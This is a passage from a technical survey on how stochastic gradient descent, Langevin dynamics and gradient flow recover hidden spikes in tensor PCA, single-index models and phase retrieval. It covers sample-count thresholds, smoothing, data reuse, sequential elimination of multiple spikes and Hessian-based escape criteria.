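The exponent also depends on the loss. If the user fits the labels with a wrong link function g, products of the coefficients of f and g replace the squares uⱼ². If this gives φ(m) = −m² + m⁴ plus a constant, SGD leaves the equator but settles at m ≈ 0.71. If the m² term is positive, SGD stays near the equator for longer than any polynomial time. The recovery theorem excludes both cases by requiring φ to decrease all the way from m = 0 to m = 1.

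### Deriving the sample counts

Near the equator −φ′(m) is about a m^(k−1) for some constant a. Let bN be the average squared length of the gradient. One step then changes the overlap by about

(δ/N) a m^(k−1) − (δ²/(2N)) b m + noise.

The second term comes from the rescaling. A noisy step lengthens the vector slightly by adding a random component, and scaling the vector back to its original length shrinks the overlap.

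With the signal term alone, an overlap that starts at N^(−1/2) reaches order one after roughly

- N/δ steps for k = 1;
- (N/δ) log N steps for k = 2;
- N^(k/2)/δ steps for k ≥ 3.

The signal can outweigh the shrinkage at a small constant δ when k is 1 or 2, but for k ≥ 3 it can do so at the start only if δ is below about N^(−(k−2)/2). The martingale gives the same limit, because over N^(k/2)/δ steps it stays below the initial overlap only if δ is at most of this order. With the largest allowed δ, and one sample per step, N^(k/2)/δ steps take N^(k−1) samples.

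Ben Arous and colleagues prove that SGD achieves strong recovery when the number of samples M is much larger than N for k = 1, N(log N)² for k = 2 and N^(k−1)(log N)² for k ≥ 3. They also prove that it fails to achieve even weak recovery when M is much smaller than N, N log N and N^(k−1) in the same three cases. The noise need not be Gaussian, and for the spiked tensor it is enough for the noise entries to have a finite sixth moment.

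These sample counts match the fixed-loss results. The tensor theorem uses samples v^(⊗k) + noise of variance 1, which have λ = N^(−1/2) in the notation used here. Averaging M of them gives one tensor with λ = √(M/N), so N^(k−1) samples correspond to λ = N^((k−2)/2), the cold-start scale. For k ≥ 3, using each tensor only once therefore increases the number of samples needed by at most logarithmic factors over what is proved sufficient for gradient flow on the averaged tensor. For k = 2, the increase is at least a factor of log N, because gradient flow can reuse the same matrix throughout its logarithmic escape time.

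Failure from a uniformly random start is proven for online SGD but is still a conjecture for Langevin dynamics on a fixed tensor. For k ≥ 3, the proof needs the step size δ to be at most of order √(N/M). If δ is bounded but larger than this, the same argument rules out recovery only up to about N^(k/2) samples. For ordinary SGD, which does not return to the sphere after each step, *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of roughly N^(max(k−1, 1)) steps on single-index models with bounded link functions.

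### Exponent 3 in a thousand dimensions

Take k = 3 and N = 1,000, and set a, b and the variance of the noise along the spike to one. A typical start has m = 0.032. The drift is positive there if δ is below 0.063, so let δ be half of that. Away from the equator the signal term also carries the usual factor 1 − m². Leaving out the martingale, the equation gives these times:

| Overlap | Samples used | Share of the total |
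|---|---|---|
| 0.032 to 0.063 | 810,000 | 58% |
| 0.063 to 0.126 | 310,000 | 22% |
| 0.126 to 0.5 | 216,000 | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 60,000 | 4% |

The total is about 1.4 million samples, close to N² = 1,000,000. More than half of them are used to double the overlap for the first time, and the estimate is still almost useless at that point.

Ben Arous and colleagues call the time before weak recovery the search phase and the rest the descent phase. They say the descent takes order N samples for every exponent. The equation gives the same result for a step size of order one. At the much smaller step size that the search requires, the descent takes about N/δ samples, still a vanishing share of the total when k ≥ 3. In the example, raising δ to 0.1 once the overlap reaches 0.5 would cut the sample count in the last row from 60,000 to about 22,000.

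Over the whole search, the martingale adds up to about 0.037, slightly more than the initial overlap. Individual runs therefore differ widely, and some lose all of that overlap. With a step ten times smaller, the martingale would reach only 0.010, but the search would take nearly ten million samples. The logarithmic factors in the recovery theorem account for the extra samples needed when the step is small enough to make such failures rare.

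In simulations with N = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues found the same contrast between the two phases. They ran SGD four times from random starts, with 300,000 samples for the link x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x. These runs used nearly all of their samples in the search phase and left the equator at visibly different times. From a warm start at m = 0.5, runs with either link closely followed the path of gradient descent on the population loss and converged quickly.

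### The critical step size

The counts above show when SGD escapes, but not its path or what happens when the steps are large. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022), by the same three authors, tracks a few summary statistics, such as the overlap, and derives the equations they obey as N grows. These equations depend on the step size. If δ tends to zero, the statistics follow gradient flow on the population loss. If δ stays at a constant c, which is the critical scaling, the accumulated squared noise adds a term to the equations.

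The spiked matrix and tensor show where this term comes from. Let each sample be Y = ℓ v^(⊗k) + W, where ℓ is a constant and W has independent entries of variance 1, and let the loss be ‖Y − x^(⊗k)‖². Here x may have any length. Write u = ⟨x, v⟩ for its component along the spike and r² for the squared length of everything perpendicular to the spike. If one unit of time is N/c steps, the limiting equations are

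du/dt = 2kℓ u^(k−1) − 2k (u² + r²)^(k−1) u,

dr²/dt = −4k (u² + r²)^(k−1) (r² − c).

Gradient flow on the population loss would have r² in place of r² − c, and the perpendicular part would shrink to zero. Each SGD step adds a short random vector. The squared lengths of these vectors accumulate, and r² settles at c.

For a matrix (k = 2), the equations have a stationary point at u = 0. If ℓ is above c, two more appear at u² = ℓ − c, where the squared overlap is 1 − c/ℓ. A large step therefore limits the final accuracy, and once c exceeds ℓ the algorithm cannot recover the spike. With c = 1, the threshold is ℓ = 1. This resembles the BBP transition, but the step size causes it, so a smaller step lowers the threshold.

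As with gradient flow, the limiting equations miss the escape from a random start. To see it, one has to magnify the equator. For k = 2 and c = 1, the rescaled variable z = √N u obeys, once r² has settled at 1,

dz = 4(ℓ − 1) z dt + √8 dB,

where B is Brownian motion. The motion near the equator is therefore a diffusion and remains random however large N is. If ℓ is below 1, the drift pulls z back to zero. If ℓ is above 1, the equator is a saddle and z grows exponentially, reaching √N after a time of about log N/(8(ℓ − 1)).

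With N = 1,000 and ℓ = 2, the escape takes about 860 samples, and the final squared overlap is 0.5. Reducing c to 0.2 raises the final squared overlap to 0.9 but lengthens the escape to about 2,400 samples.

For k ≥ 3 the signal drops out of the magnified equation at any fixed ℓ. What remains at c = 1 is

dz = −2k z dt + 2√k dB,

an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which keeps fluctuating around zero with variance 1. The overlap then looks like that of a fresh random vector at every moment. This is the same obstacle as the shrinkage term in the sphere calculation, and it explains why exponents of 3 or more need a step size that falls with N.

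*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) extends the analysis to single-index models. At the critical step size, the process near the stationary point always reverts to the mean if the exponent is at least 3. If the exponent is 2, the process can either revert to the mean or move away from it. In phase retrieval, where the link is x², which of these happens depends on both the step size and the noise level.

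### Smoothing the loss

The count N^(k−1) depends on the loss that SGD follows. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, reduce it to N^(k/2) for single-index models with exponent k ≥ 3. Their algorithm still uses each sample once, but it replaces the loss at x by its average over the points

(x + s z)/√(1 + s²),

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to x and s sets the width of the smoothing. This averages over candidate estimates, so it needs no extra data.

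Let S be the average component of one sample's gradient along the spike and V the average squared length of that gradient. With the best step size at each moment, m² grows by about ρ = S²/V per sample. Without smoothing, S is about m^(k−1) and V is about N, so ρ is about m^(2k−2)/N. Smoothing weakens both the signal and the noise. When m is below s/√N, it weakens the noise by more, which raises ρ. Above that level, it leaves ρ unchanged.

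For k = 3 and N = 1,000, the largest smoothing width the theorem allows is s = N^(1/4) ≈ 5.6. At a random start, smoothing at this width reduces the signal by a factor of about 5.6 and the length of the noise by a factor of about 178, so ρ rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. The overlap then reaches N^(−1/4) ≈ 0.18 after about 31,000 samples and 0.5 after another 28,000. Without smoothing, the same formula gives about a million samples. These figures ignore constant factors.

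With smoothing width s, the search takes N^(k−1) s^(4−2k) samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is N^(k/2) at the largest width. The algorithm then turns off the smoothing and takes another N/ε samples to bring the loss within ε of its minimum.

| Exponent | Example of a link | Online SGD, N = 1,000 | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, x³ | 1,000 | no gain |
| 2 | x², absolute value of x | 6,900 | no gain in the power of N |
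| 3 | x³ − 3x | 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 4 | x² e^(−x²) | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The counts in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors, except for the log N at exponent 2. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives the last example.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction with exponents k = 3, 4 and 5 in N = 256 to 8,192 dimensions, counting the samples needed to reach m² = 0.5. The fitted powers of N were close to k/2 in all three cases.

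Smoothing works for the same reason that averaging gradients works in tensor PCA, and N^(k/2) samples correspond to the algorithmic threshold in tensor PCA. This correspondence is heuristic, because samples from a single-index model combine into a tensor whose noise has a different structure from the noise in tensor PCA.

The power k/2 also matches a lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages of the label y multiplied by functions of the input. Gradients of the squared loss have this form when each sample is fresh. Converting the error allowed in these averages into a number of samples relies on a standard heuristic.

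### Using a sample more than once

Reusing data can take SGD below this bound. Suppose SGD takes two consecutive steps on the same pair (a, y). The first step moves x along a by an amount that depends on y, which changes ⟨a, x⟩. Since the squared length of a is about N, a step of order 1/N changes this product by order one. The second gradient therefore multiplies y by a function that depends on y, and so contains powers of y.

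These powers matter because transforming the labels can lower the information exponent. For f = x³ − 3x, the exponent is 3. Without label noise, squaring the labels lowers it to 2 and cubing them lowers it to 1. The generative exponent is the smallest exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that it is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials.

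*From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that SGD that visits each sample twice needs about N^(max(p−1, 1)) samples, where p is the generative exponent. For x³ − 3x, this is about N instead of N². Whether this reduction occurs depends on the step size. With suitable settings, SGD that reuses batches can learn any polynomial link from a number of samples linear in N, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the number of samples needed again depends on the information exponent.

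*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies even links with exponent 2, for which one-pass SGD needs about N log N samples. Repeating each sample does not remove the log N factor, since no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent below 2. Full-batch descent, which uses all the data at every step, needs fewer samples because it reuses the same ones throughout its logarithmic number of steps.

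Reusing all the samples at every step makes the estimate depend on the noise again, but this does little harm when data are plentiful. In *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent*, Han (2025) proves that full-batch descent stays close to the population path when the number of samples is much larger than N. The result covers a broad class of single-index models, and the inputs need not be Gaussian. The error grows with running time, but under suitable conditions the guarantee holds until the descent converges.

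When the number of samples is only proportional to N, the limiting description again involves equations with memory. As in the spiked matrix model, these equations don't capture the escape from a random start. In *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, Chen and Shen (2025) instead start from the top eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, which already has a useful overlap with the hidden direction, and derive the limiting equations for this start.

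## Several spikes at once

With one spike, the main question is whether descent finds it. When a tensor hides several spikes, descent may find some and miss others, and the strongest one does not always come first. The usual model has r spikes v₁, …, v_r of length 1, all orthogonal to one another:

Y = √N (λ₁ v₁^(⊗k) + … + λ_r v_r^(⊗k)) + W.

The entries of W are independent with variance 1. Both r and the signal-to-noise ratios λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_r, called strengths below, stay fixed as N grows. The algorithm receives M independent observations of this form.

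The estimate is now a matrix X with r orthogonal columns x₁, …, x_r, each of length √N. In place of a single overlap there is an r × r matrix of overlaps,

m_ij = ⟨v_i, x_j⟩/√N,

where i labels the spike and j the column of X. Maximum likelihood fits the sum of the λ_j x_j^(⊗k) to the data. Since the columns are orthogonal, the squared length of this sum is constant, and the loss averaged over the observations is

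L(X) = −N Σ λ_iλ_j m_ij^k + noise,

with the sum running over all i and j. Column j has weight λ_j in this loss, so the user has to know the strengths. The signal part is lowest when every column points along the spike of its own strength.

Other arrangements can also be stable. For r = 2, the signal part of the loss is −N(λ₁² + λ₂²) at the correct arrangement and −2Nλ₁λ₂ if the two columns are swapped, which is higher by N(λ₁ − λ₂)². For k ≥ 3, the swapped arrangement is still a local minimum, so a descent that reaches it stays there. This is because turning the columns by a small angle φ lowers the two large overlaps by about φ²/2, while the other two rise only to about φ and enter the loss as φ^k. The swapped columns still contain both spikes, and the user can correct the labels afterwards because ⟨Y, x_j^(⊗k)⟩ measures the strength of the spike that column j has found.

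An algorithm can succeed in three senses. Exact recovery means that each column aligns with its own spike. Recovery up to a permutation means that each column aligns with a different spike, but not necessarily its own. Recovery of the span means only that the columns span the same r-dimensional space as the spikes.

Three companion papers by Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo analyse the model. *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization* (2026) studies Langevin dynamics, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA* (2024) studies online SGD, and *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) studies gradient flow.

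### Sequential elimination

Without noise, the overlaps under gradient flow obey

dm_ij/dt = kλ_iλ_j m_ij^(k−1) − (a correction that keeps the columns orthogonal).

Every term of the correction is a product of k + 1 overlaps, so it is negligible near the equator. There, each overlap grows as if it were alone, and for k ≥ 3 it reaches order one at about

T_ij = 1/(k(k − 2) λ_iλ_j m_ij(0)^(k−2)).

The overlap with the largest product λ_iλ_j m_ij(0)^(k−2) therefore escapes first. *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) had shown that power iteration with a single vector follows a similar rule and converges to the spike with the largest λ_i|m_i(0)|^(k−2). Under this rule, when k = 3 and the strengths are 2 and 1, about 30 per cent of random starts converge to the weaker spike. For a matrix, k = 2, so the starting overlap drops out and power iteration finds the strongest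 spike.

The correction matters once one overlap is large. Suppose column 1 is nearly aligned with spike 1. The column has a fixed length, so its overlaps with the other spikes must shrink. The other columns must stay orthogonal to column 1, so their overlaps with spike 1 must shrink too. For r = 2, Ben Arous and colleagues show that m₁₂ and m₂₁ begin to fall when m₁₁ passes a level of order N^(−(k−2)/(2k)), which is about 0.1 for k = 3 and a million dimensions.

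The overlap m₂₂ involves neither spike 1 nor column 1. It may decrease while m₁₁ rises, but by at most order (log N)/N, much less than its starting size of N^(−1/2). Once m₁₂ and m₂₁ are small enough, m₂₂ grows as a single spike's overlap would. With more spikes, the process repeats until every column aligns with a spike. The three papers call this sequential elimination.

The starting point determines the final pairing through a procedure called greedy maximum selection. The products λ_iλ_j m_ij(0)^(k−2) form an r × r table, and the largest entry pairs a spike with a column. Once that entry's row and column are deleted from the table, the largest remaining entry gives the next pair, and so on.

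As with one spike, the sign of an overlap matters only for odd k, when a negative overlap gets stuck at the equator. For odd k, the procedure therefore replaces negative entries with zero and stops when only zeros remain, so it may miss some spikes. With two spikes of equal strength and k = 3, it finds both from only about 35 per cent of random starts. The theorems below that guarantee recovery of every spike therefore require starting overlaps with suitable signs when k is odd.

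### An example in which the weaker spike comes first

Take r = 2, k = 3, N = 10,000 and strengths of 2 and 1. A typical starting overlap is 0.01. Suppose the four overlaps are as follows.

| | Starting overlap | Product λ_iλ_j m_ij(0) | Escape time if alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁₁ (strong spike, column 1) | 0.005 | 0.020 | 16.7 |
| m₁₂ (strong spike, column 2) | 0.008 | 0.016 | 20.8 |
| m₂₁ (weak spike, column 1) | 0.015 | 0.030 | 11.1 |
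| m₂₂ (weak spike, column 2) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 33.3 |

The largest product belongs to m₂₁, so column 1 should find the weaker spike. Following the full equations without noise gives these overlaps:

| Time | m₁₁ | m₁₂ | m₂₁ | m₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
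| 22 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

On its own, m₁₁ would have escaped second, at about t = 17. Instead it peaks at 0.013 when m₂₁ is about 0.3, and then collapses. m₁₂, the only overlap that shares neither spike nor column with m₂₁, escapes about ten units of time later, almost exactly when it would have on its own. The flow ends at the swapped arrangement, with a loss of −4N instead of −5N.

With the same starting overlaps, column 1 would have recovered the stronger spike if λ₁ had been more than three times λ₂. For random starts with positive overlaps, the selection rule gives a swap about 39 per cent of the time when λ₁/λ₂ is 2, and about 10 per cent when it is 9.

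The exact-recovery theorem for online SGD is far more cautious. For success with probability 1 − 1/η, it requires each strength to exceed the next by a factor of at least

((24/√(2π)) η √(log η))^(k−2).

For a success rate of 90 per cent, this factor is about 145 when k = 3 and about 21,000 when k = 4. The theorem has the right form, since only a large enough ratio can make up for an unlucky start, but the constants come from the proof.

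### The sample counts in one normalisation

The table gives the main results for k ≥ 3, where ε is any positive constant. "Separated" means that each strength exceeds the next by a large factor that does not depend on N but grows with the desired success probability.

| Dynamics | What it recovers | Observations M | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | the strongest spike, in column 1 | N^(k−2+ε) | λ₁ separated from λ₂ |
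| Langevin | every spike exactly | order N^(k−1) | all separated |
| Gradient flow | the first spike selected | N^(k−2+ε) | any |
| Gradient flow | every spike up to a permutation | well above N^(k−1) | any |
| Online SGD | every spike up to a permutation | well above N^(k−2) log N | any |
| Online SGD | every spike exactly | well above N^(k−2) log N | all separated |

The three papers scale the signal and the noise in the same way, so the numbers of observations they require can be compared. Each observation has signal-to-noise ratios λ_i in this report's notation, and M observations are equivalent to one tensor with ratios λ_i√M. Having N^(k−2) observations therefore corresponds to a ratio of order N^((k−2)/2), the cold-start scale for one spike, and having N^(k−1) observations corresponds to a ratio of order N^((k−1)/2).

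In the one-spike theorem, online SGD needs N^(k−1) observations, but those observations are much noisier, and the number is equivalent to N^(k−2) in the units used here. Online SGD therefore needs the same power of N for several spikes as for one.

The factor of N between the number of observations for online SGD and for the two continuous-time methods does not disappear in this way. For k = 3 and N = 1 million dimensions, online SGD needs about a million observations, ignoring the logarithmic factor, while the theorems for Langevin dynamics and gradient flow require a trillion.

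The factor comes from the disorder drift. As with one spike, the proofs can bound this drift near N^(−1/2) until the first spike emerges, but for the later spikes they use the worst-case bound of order one. Online SGD avoids the problem because every step uses a new observation.

Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the larger count to their method of proof and point out that no lower bound rules out recovery of all spikes with fewer observations. Their simulations of gradient flow support this view. With N = 1,000, k = 3 and strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the flow recovered all three spikes, up to a permutation, from 1,000 observations, which is N^(k−2), or a thousandth of N^(k−1). With strengths of 2, 1 and 0.1, it recovered the first two spikes but not the third.

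The one-spike escape condition, applied to each spike separately, explains both outcomes. It requires λ_i√M to be at least about √N ≈ 32. In the first simulation, the values are 95, 63 and 32. In the second, the weakest spike's value is only 3.2, so it probably would not have emerged even on its own. These are single runs at one size, so they cannot establish how the required number of observations scales with N, but they show that several spikes can emerge with far fewer observations than the theorem assumes.

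In the simulation of online SGD, N was 500 and the strengths were again 3, 2 and 1. With 3,200 observations, close to N log N ≈ 3,100, the algorithm recovered a permutation of the spikes.

Langevin dynamics is the only one of the three without a theorem on recovery up to a permutation. The random kicks can move the overlaps by amounts comparable to their starting values and so change which product is largest. Ben Arous and colleagues rule this out by requiring separated strengths, and leave a finer argument to future work. At N^(k−1) observations the requirement looks unnecessary. The spikes then emerge within order N^(−1/2) in their units of time, and the kicks move an overlap by only about N^(−3/4) during that period. The largest product should therefore almost always stay the largest, and recovery up to a permutation should hold for any strengths, but nobody has proved it.

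### Two or more spikes in a matrix

For k = 2, the overlaps near the equator grow exponentially, m_ij at rate 2λ_iλ_j. The time an overlap takes to reach order one is about

log N / (4λ_iλ_j),

and the exact starting value changes this only by a constant. When N is large, the strengths therefore decide the order. A ratio slightly above 1 is enough, as long as it does not depend on N, and each column finds its own spike.

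The swapped arrangement also stops being a minimum. Turning the columns away from it by an angle φ lowers one pair of squared overlaps by φ² and raises the other by the same amount. This lowers the loss by N(λ₁ − λ₂)²φ², so the swap is a saddle.

Elimination is less clear-cut for matrices than for tensors because the other overlaps do not stay near zero while the first one grows. In a million dimensions with strengths of 2 and 1, for example, every overlap starts near 0.001. By the time m₁₁ reaches order one, m₁₂ and m₂₁ have grown to about 0.03 and m₂₂ to about 0.006. m₁₂ and m₂₁ begin to fall only when m₁₁ passes about √(λ₂/λ₁), which is 0.71 here. When the strengths are close together, the order of recovery is reliable only if the dimension is very large.

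The number of observations also depends on the strengths:

- Langevin dynamics finds the strongest spike with N^ε observations and all spikes with N^(1 − λ_r²/λ₁² + ε), for any positive ε.
- Online SGD finds all spikes if M is well above N^(½(1 − λ_r²/λ₁²)) (log N)².

For strengths of 2 and 1, the exponents are 0.75 + ε and 0.375. In the same units, online SGD needs only slightly more than (log N)² observations for a single spike. Ben Arous and colleagues trace the extra power of N to the retraction, the operation that makes the columns orthogonal again after each step. It can destabilise the algorithm if the steps are too large. In one simulation with N = 500, strengths of 2 and 1 and only 70 observations, both overlaps became large before the algorithm became unstable. With 230 observations, smaller steps and strengths of 3, 2 and 1, it recovered all three spikes exactly.

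The Langevin theorems also cover gradient flow, but gradient flow probably doesn't need the extra observations. For k = 2 the loss is a weighted sum of terms −λ_j x_jᵀYx_j. If the strengths and the eigenvalues are all distinct, the columns at every minimum are the top r eigenvectors of the symmetrised average matrix, in order and up to sign. Gradient flow reaches such a minimum from almost every starting point if it runs long enough. These eigenvectors align fully with the spikes if M grows with N, however slowly, because averaging multiplies each strength by √M.

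If all the strengths are equal, only the span is recoverable. Rotating the columns among themselves does not change the loss, and rotating the spikes among themselves does not change the data. The natural measure of progress is then the set of eigenvalues θ₁, …, θ_r of MᵀM, where M in this product stands for the matrix of overlaps. Without noise, each follows its own equation,

dθ/dt = 4λ²θ(1 − θ),

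so all of them rise steadily from about 1/N to 1. At the end, the columns span the same space as the spikes but are a rotated version of them, and the starting point determines the rotation. Langevin dynamics achieves this with N^ε observations, and online SGD with slightly more than (log N)³.

For tensors, equal strengths cause no such difficulty, because a sum of k-th powers changes under rotation when k ≥ 3. In a noise-free calculation with k = 3 and four spikes of equal strength, the columns recovered all four, in an order that depended only on the starting point. The matrix case remains open when the strengths differ by an amount that shrinks as N grows.

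### Many directions in a two-layer network

Requiring orthogonal columns is natural for spikes but unusual in machine learning. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) remove this constraint in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. Each label is a sum of terms a_p f(⟨v_p, x⟩) with orthogonal directions v_p, where x is now a Gaussian input and f is an even function with an information exponent k above 2. They train a two-layer network on these labels with online SGD, starting from very small weights.

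Greedy maximum selection still determines which neuron finds which direction, but the elimination works differently. As a neuron aligns with v_p, its length grows until its output matches a_p f(⟨v_p, x⟩). That term then disappears from the error, so the other neurons are no longer pulled towards v_p. Ren and colleagues call this automatic deflation. They prove that each direction emerges abruptly, at a time inversely proportional to a_p m^(k−2), where m is the starting overlap of the neuron that finds it. About P log P neurons are enough to find P directions. If the strengths a_p fall as a power of p, the many abrupt drops in the loss add up to a smooth power law.

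*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies the corresponding case of order 2, where the number of directions may grow as a power of N. The directions again emerge in order of strength, at times proportional to 1/λ_j. In the spiked matrix the times are proportional to 1/λ_j² because column j has a preset weight λ_j. The neurons of the quadratic network have no such weights, and rotating them among themselves does not change the network's output. The paper therefore measures recovery by how much of each v_j lies in the span of the neurons, not by the direction of any single neuron, even when the strengths are unequal.

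Common activation functions contain both second-order and higher-order terms, so they combine the two kinds of behaviour. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses such functions for r directions of equal strength, where r grows like a power of log N. The network first fits the average label. The second-order term then draws the neurons into the span of the directions, as in a matrix with equal strengths, and the higher-order terms then separate the individual directions. Up to logarithmic factors, these stages end at times of order 1/r, 1 and r respectively.

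The neurons in this model start at ordinary size, so their combined output matters from the beginning. Once the network has fitted the average label, the total squared length of the neurons is nearly fixed, and neurons that point along one of the directions grow while the rest shrink. The proof covers a slightly modified gradient flow with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. In a simulation with 20 directions in 100 dimensions, 250 neurons and 50,000 samples, plain gradient descent went through the same stages.

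## Tests in phase retrieval and small neural networks

In the matrix-tensor model, gradient flow escapes the equator when the minima that attract it turn into saddles that descend towards the spike. The threshold for this has a short formula because the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere on the sphere. In machine learning, the loss is a sum of errors over data points, and its randomness comes from the data. Researchers have tested whether the Hessian still predicts success in that setting, mostly on phase retrieval.

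### Phase retrieval

Phase retrieval is the task of recovering a hidden vector from the sizes of its projections onto random directions. It comes from imaging, where detectors record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. Theorists usually study a version with real numbers, in which only the signs of the projections are missing.

The hidden vector v has length 1, and the sensing vector a has N independent standard Gaussian entries. The measurement is y², where y = ⟨a, v⟩. An estimate x of length √N predicts ŷ², where ŷ = ⟨a, x⟩/√N. According to *Phase Retrieval* (2022), fitting x to such measurements is equivalent to training a single-layer neural network with a quadratic activation.

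With M measurements, the sample ratio α = M/N serves as the signal-to-noise ratio. When N is large, no method beats random guessing if α is below 0.5. Perfect recovery is possible in principle above α = 1, and AMP achieves it above 1.13.

The simplest loss is

L(x) = ½ Σ (ŷᵢ² − yᵢ²)².

Its average over the sensing vectors is 2αN(1 − m²), where m is the overlap of x with v. This has the same shape as the signal part of the spiked matrix loss, so the information exponent is 2. With a finite sample ratio, the randomness of the data can hide this slope. The Hessian along the sphere is

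H = (1/N) Σ wᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ − μI, with wᵢ = 6ŷᵢ² − 2yᵢ²,

where μ keeps x on the sphere. The weight wᵢ is negative when the true value yᵢ² is more than three times the prediction ŷᵢ². This happens most often when yᵢ² is large, and then aᵢ has a large component along v. The negative weights therefore bend the loss downwards along v. If the bend is strong enough, a BBP transition separates one eigenvalue from the bulk. Unlike in the matrix-tensor model, the weights depend on the predictions and change as x moves.

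### The first test

In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) first shuffled the measurements among the sensing vectors to find out where gradient descent stops if it never finds the signal. Shuffling removes all information about v but keeps the same set of values. Descent on the shuffled data slowly settled at a plateau, which they identified with the threshold states, the counterparts of the threshold minima in the matrix-tensor model.

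Runs on the original data approached the same plateau. With N = 16,384, they stayed on the plateau at α = 6 and left it quickly at α = 18 and 24. At α = 12, some runs found the signal and others lingered on the plateau. In a run with N = 2,048 and α = 10, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian separated from the bulk at about the time the loss reached the plateau, and gradient descent then converged to the signal.

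Sarao Mannelli and colleagues predicted the threshold value of α by combining three conditions at the threshold states: one eigenvalue is about to leave the bulk, the bulk touches zero, and μ has the value that keeps x on the sphere. All three depend on the joint distribution of y and ŷ at those states. They estimated this distribution with an approximate replica calculation and obtained α ≈ 13.8. Earlier proofs that gradient descent succeeds from a random start required M to exceed N by a factor that is a power of log N, so a finite threshold suggests that this factor is unnecessary.

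In simulations with up to 8,192 dimensions, gradient descent succeeded with fewer samples than predicted. A large fraction of runs converged to the signal, generally before α reached about 7. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues could not explain the difference or tell whether it would persist at larger N.

### A descending direction that disappears

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024) found a likely explanation in *From Zero to Hero* (published in a journal in 2025 as *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization*) by following the Hessian over the whole descent. They divided each term of the loss by c + y², where c is a positive constant. The weights then become (6ŷ² − 2y²)/(c + y²), which cannot fall below −2. This gives the bulk of the Hessian a sharp lower edge, so one can tell when an eigenvalue has left the bulk.

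For c = 1, the Hessian at a random start has a descending direction towards the signal when α exceeds 1.13. AMP's threshold for perfect recovery is also 1.13, but it is a different quantity, since changing c to 0.1 raises the Hessian's threshold to 2.16 and does not change AMP's. With c = 1, the descending direction exists at the threshold states only when α exceeds about 6.55. Between 1.13 and 6.55, the direction is present at the start and disappears during the descent. At α ≈ 5.05, for example, it lasts until time t = 3.

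The formula for the weights suggests why. Descent brings ŷ² closer to y² for many measurements even while the overlap with v stays near zero. Where the fit is perfect, the weight is 4y²/(c + y²), which is positive and largest for the largest measurements. So the sensing vectors that initially bent the loss downwards along v later bend it upwards. This cannot happen in the matrix-tensor model, where the bend and the noise strength are the same everywhere on the equator, so the condition for a descending direction is the same at the start as at the threshold minima.

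In the limit of infinite N, the initial direction doesn't help, because it lasts only for a fixed time, while escape from the equator takes a time of order log N, as in the spiked matrix model. But at finite N, the overlap may become sizeable before the direction disappears.

Bonnaire and colleagues show this in a run with N = 2,048 and α = 3.1, less than half the predicted threshold. When the loss reached its plateau, the overlap was already about 0.4 in absolute value. Threshold states at that overlap still have a descending direction, and the run went on to recover the signal. For N from 256 to 8,192, the sample ratio needed for a given success rate increased with log N, as the argument predicts.

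To test the infinite-N prediction, Bonnaire and colleagues had to remove this head start. For 60,000 steps they subtracted the component of x along v to keep the descent on the equator, and then they let it run freely. Success now began at α ≈ 5.5 for all the sizes they tried. Making the step ten times smaller raised this value only to about 5.65, still below the predicted 6.55, and they suspect further finite-size effects. The agreement is closer for c = 0.1, where the predicted value is 4.65 and the observed value is about 4.5.

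They also started descent from the lowest eigenvector of the initial Hessian, which makes full use of the early direction. Perfect recovery then began at α ≈ 2.14. For α between 1.13 and 2.14, runs ended with a partial overlap, so some minima away from the equator also trap the descent.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the early successes in the 2020 study to the same head start. This is plausible, but the link is less direct because, without the denominator, very large measurements can have arbitrarily negative weights. The initial Hessian therefore has no sharp lower edge in the limit of large N.

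### Wider networks at the start

If the initial Hessian helps descent at finite N, it matters how a network's design changes that Hessian. In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) study a network whose output is the average of p squared projections. A "teacher" network of the same form, with p* hidden units, produces the labels. Phase retrieval is the case p = p* = 1, and the network is overparameterised when p is larger than p*.

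Increasing p generally lowers the sample ratio at which the initial Hessian has a direction correlated with the teacher. As p grows very large, this ratio approaches p*/2, which for a single teacher unit is 0.5, the value below which no method works. The ratio falls because averaging over many random hidden units makes the network's initial output almost constant, so the weights in the Hessian depend almost entirely on the true labels and hardly on one random choice of x. In tensor PCA, averaging gradients or Hessians over many points similarly lowers the required signal to the algorithmic threshold.

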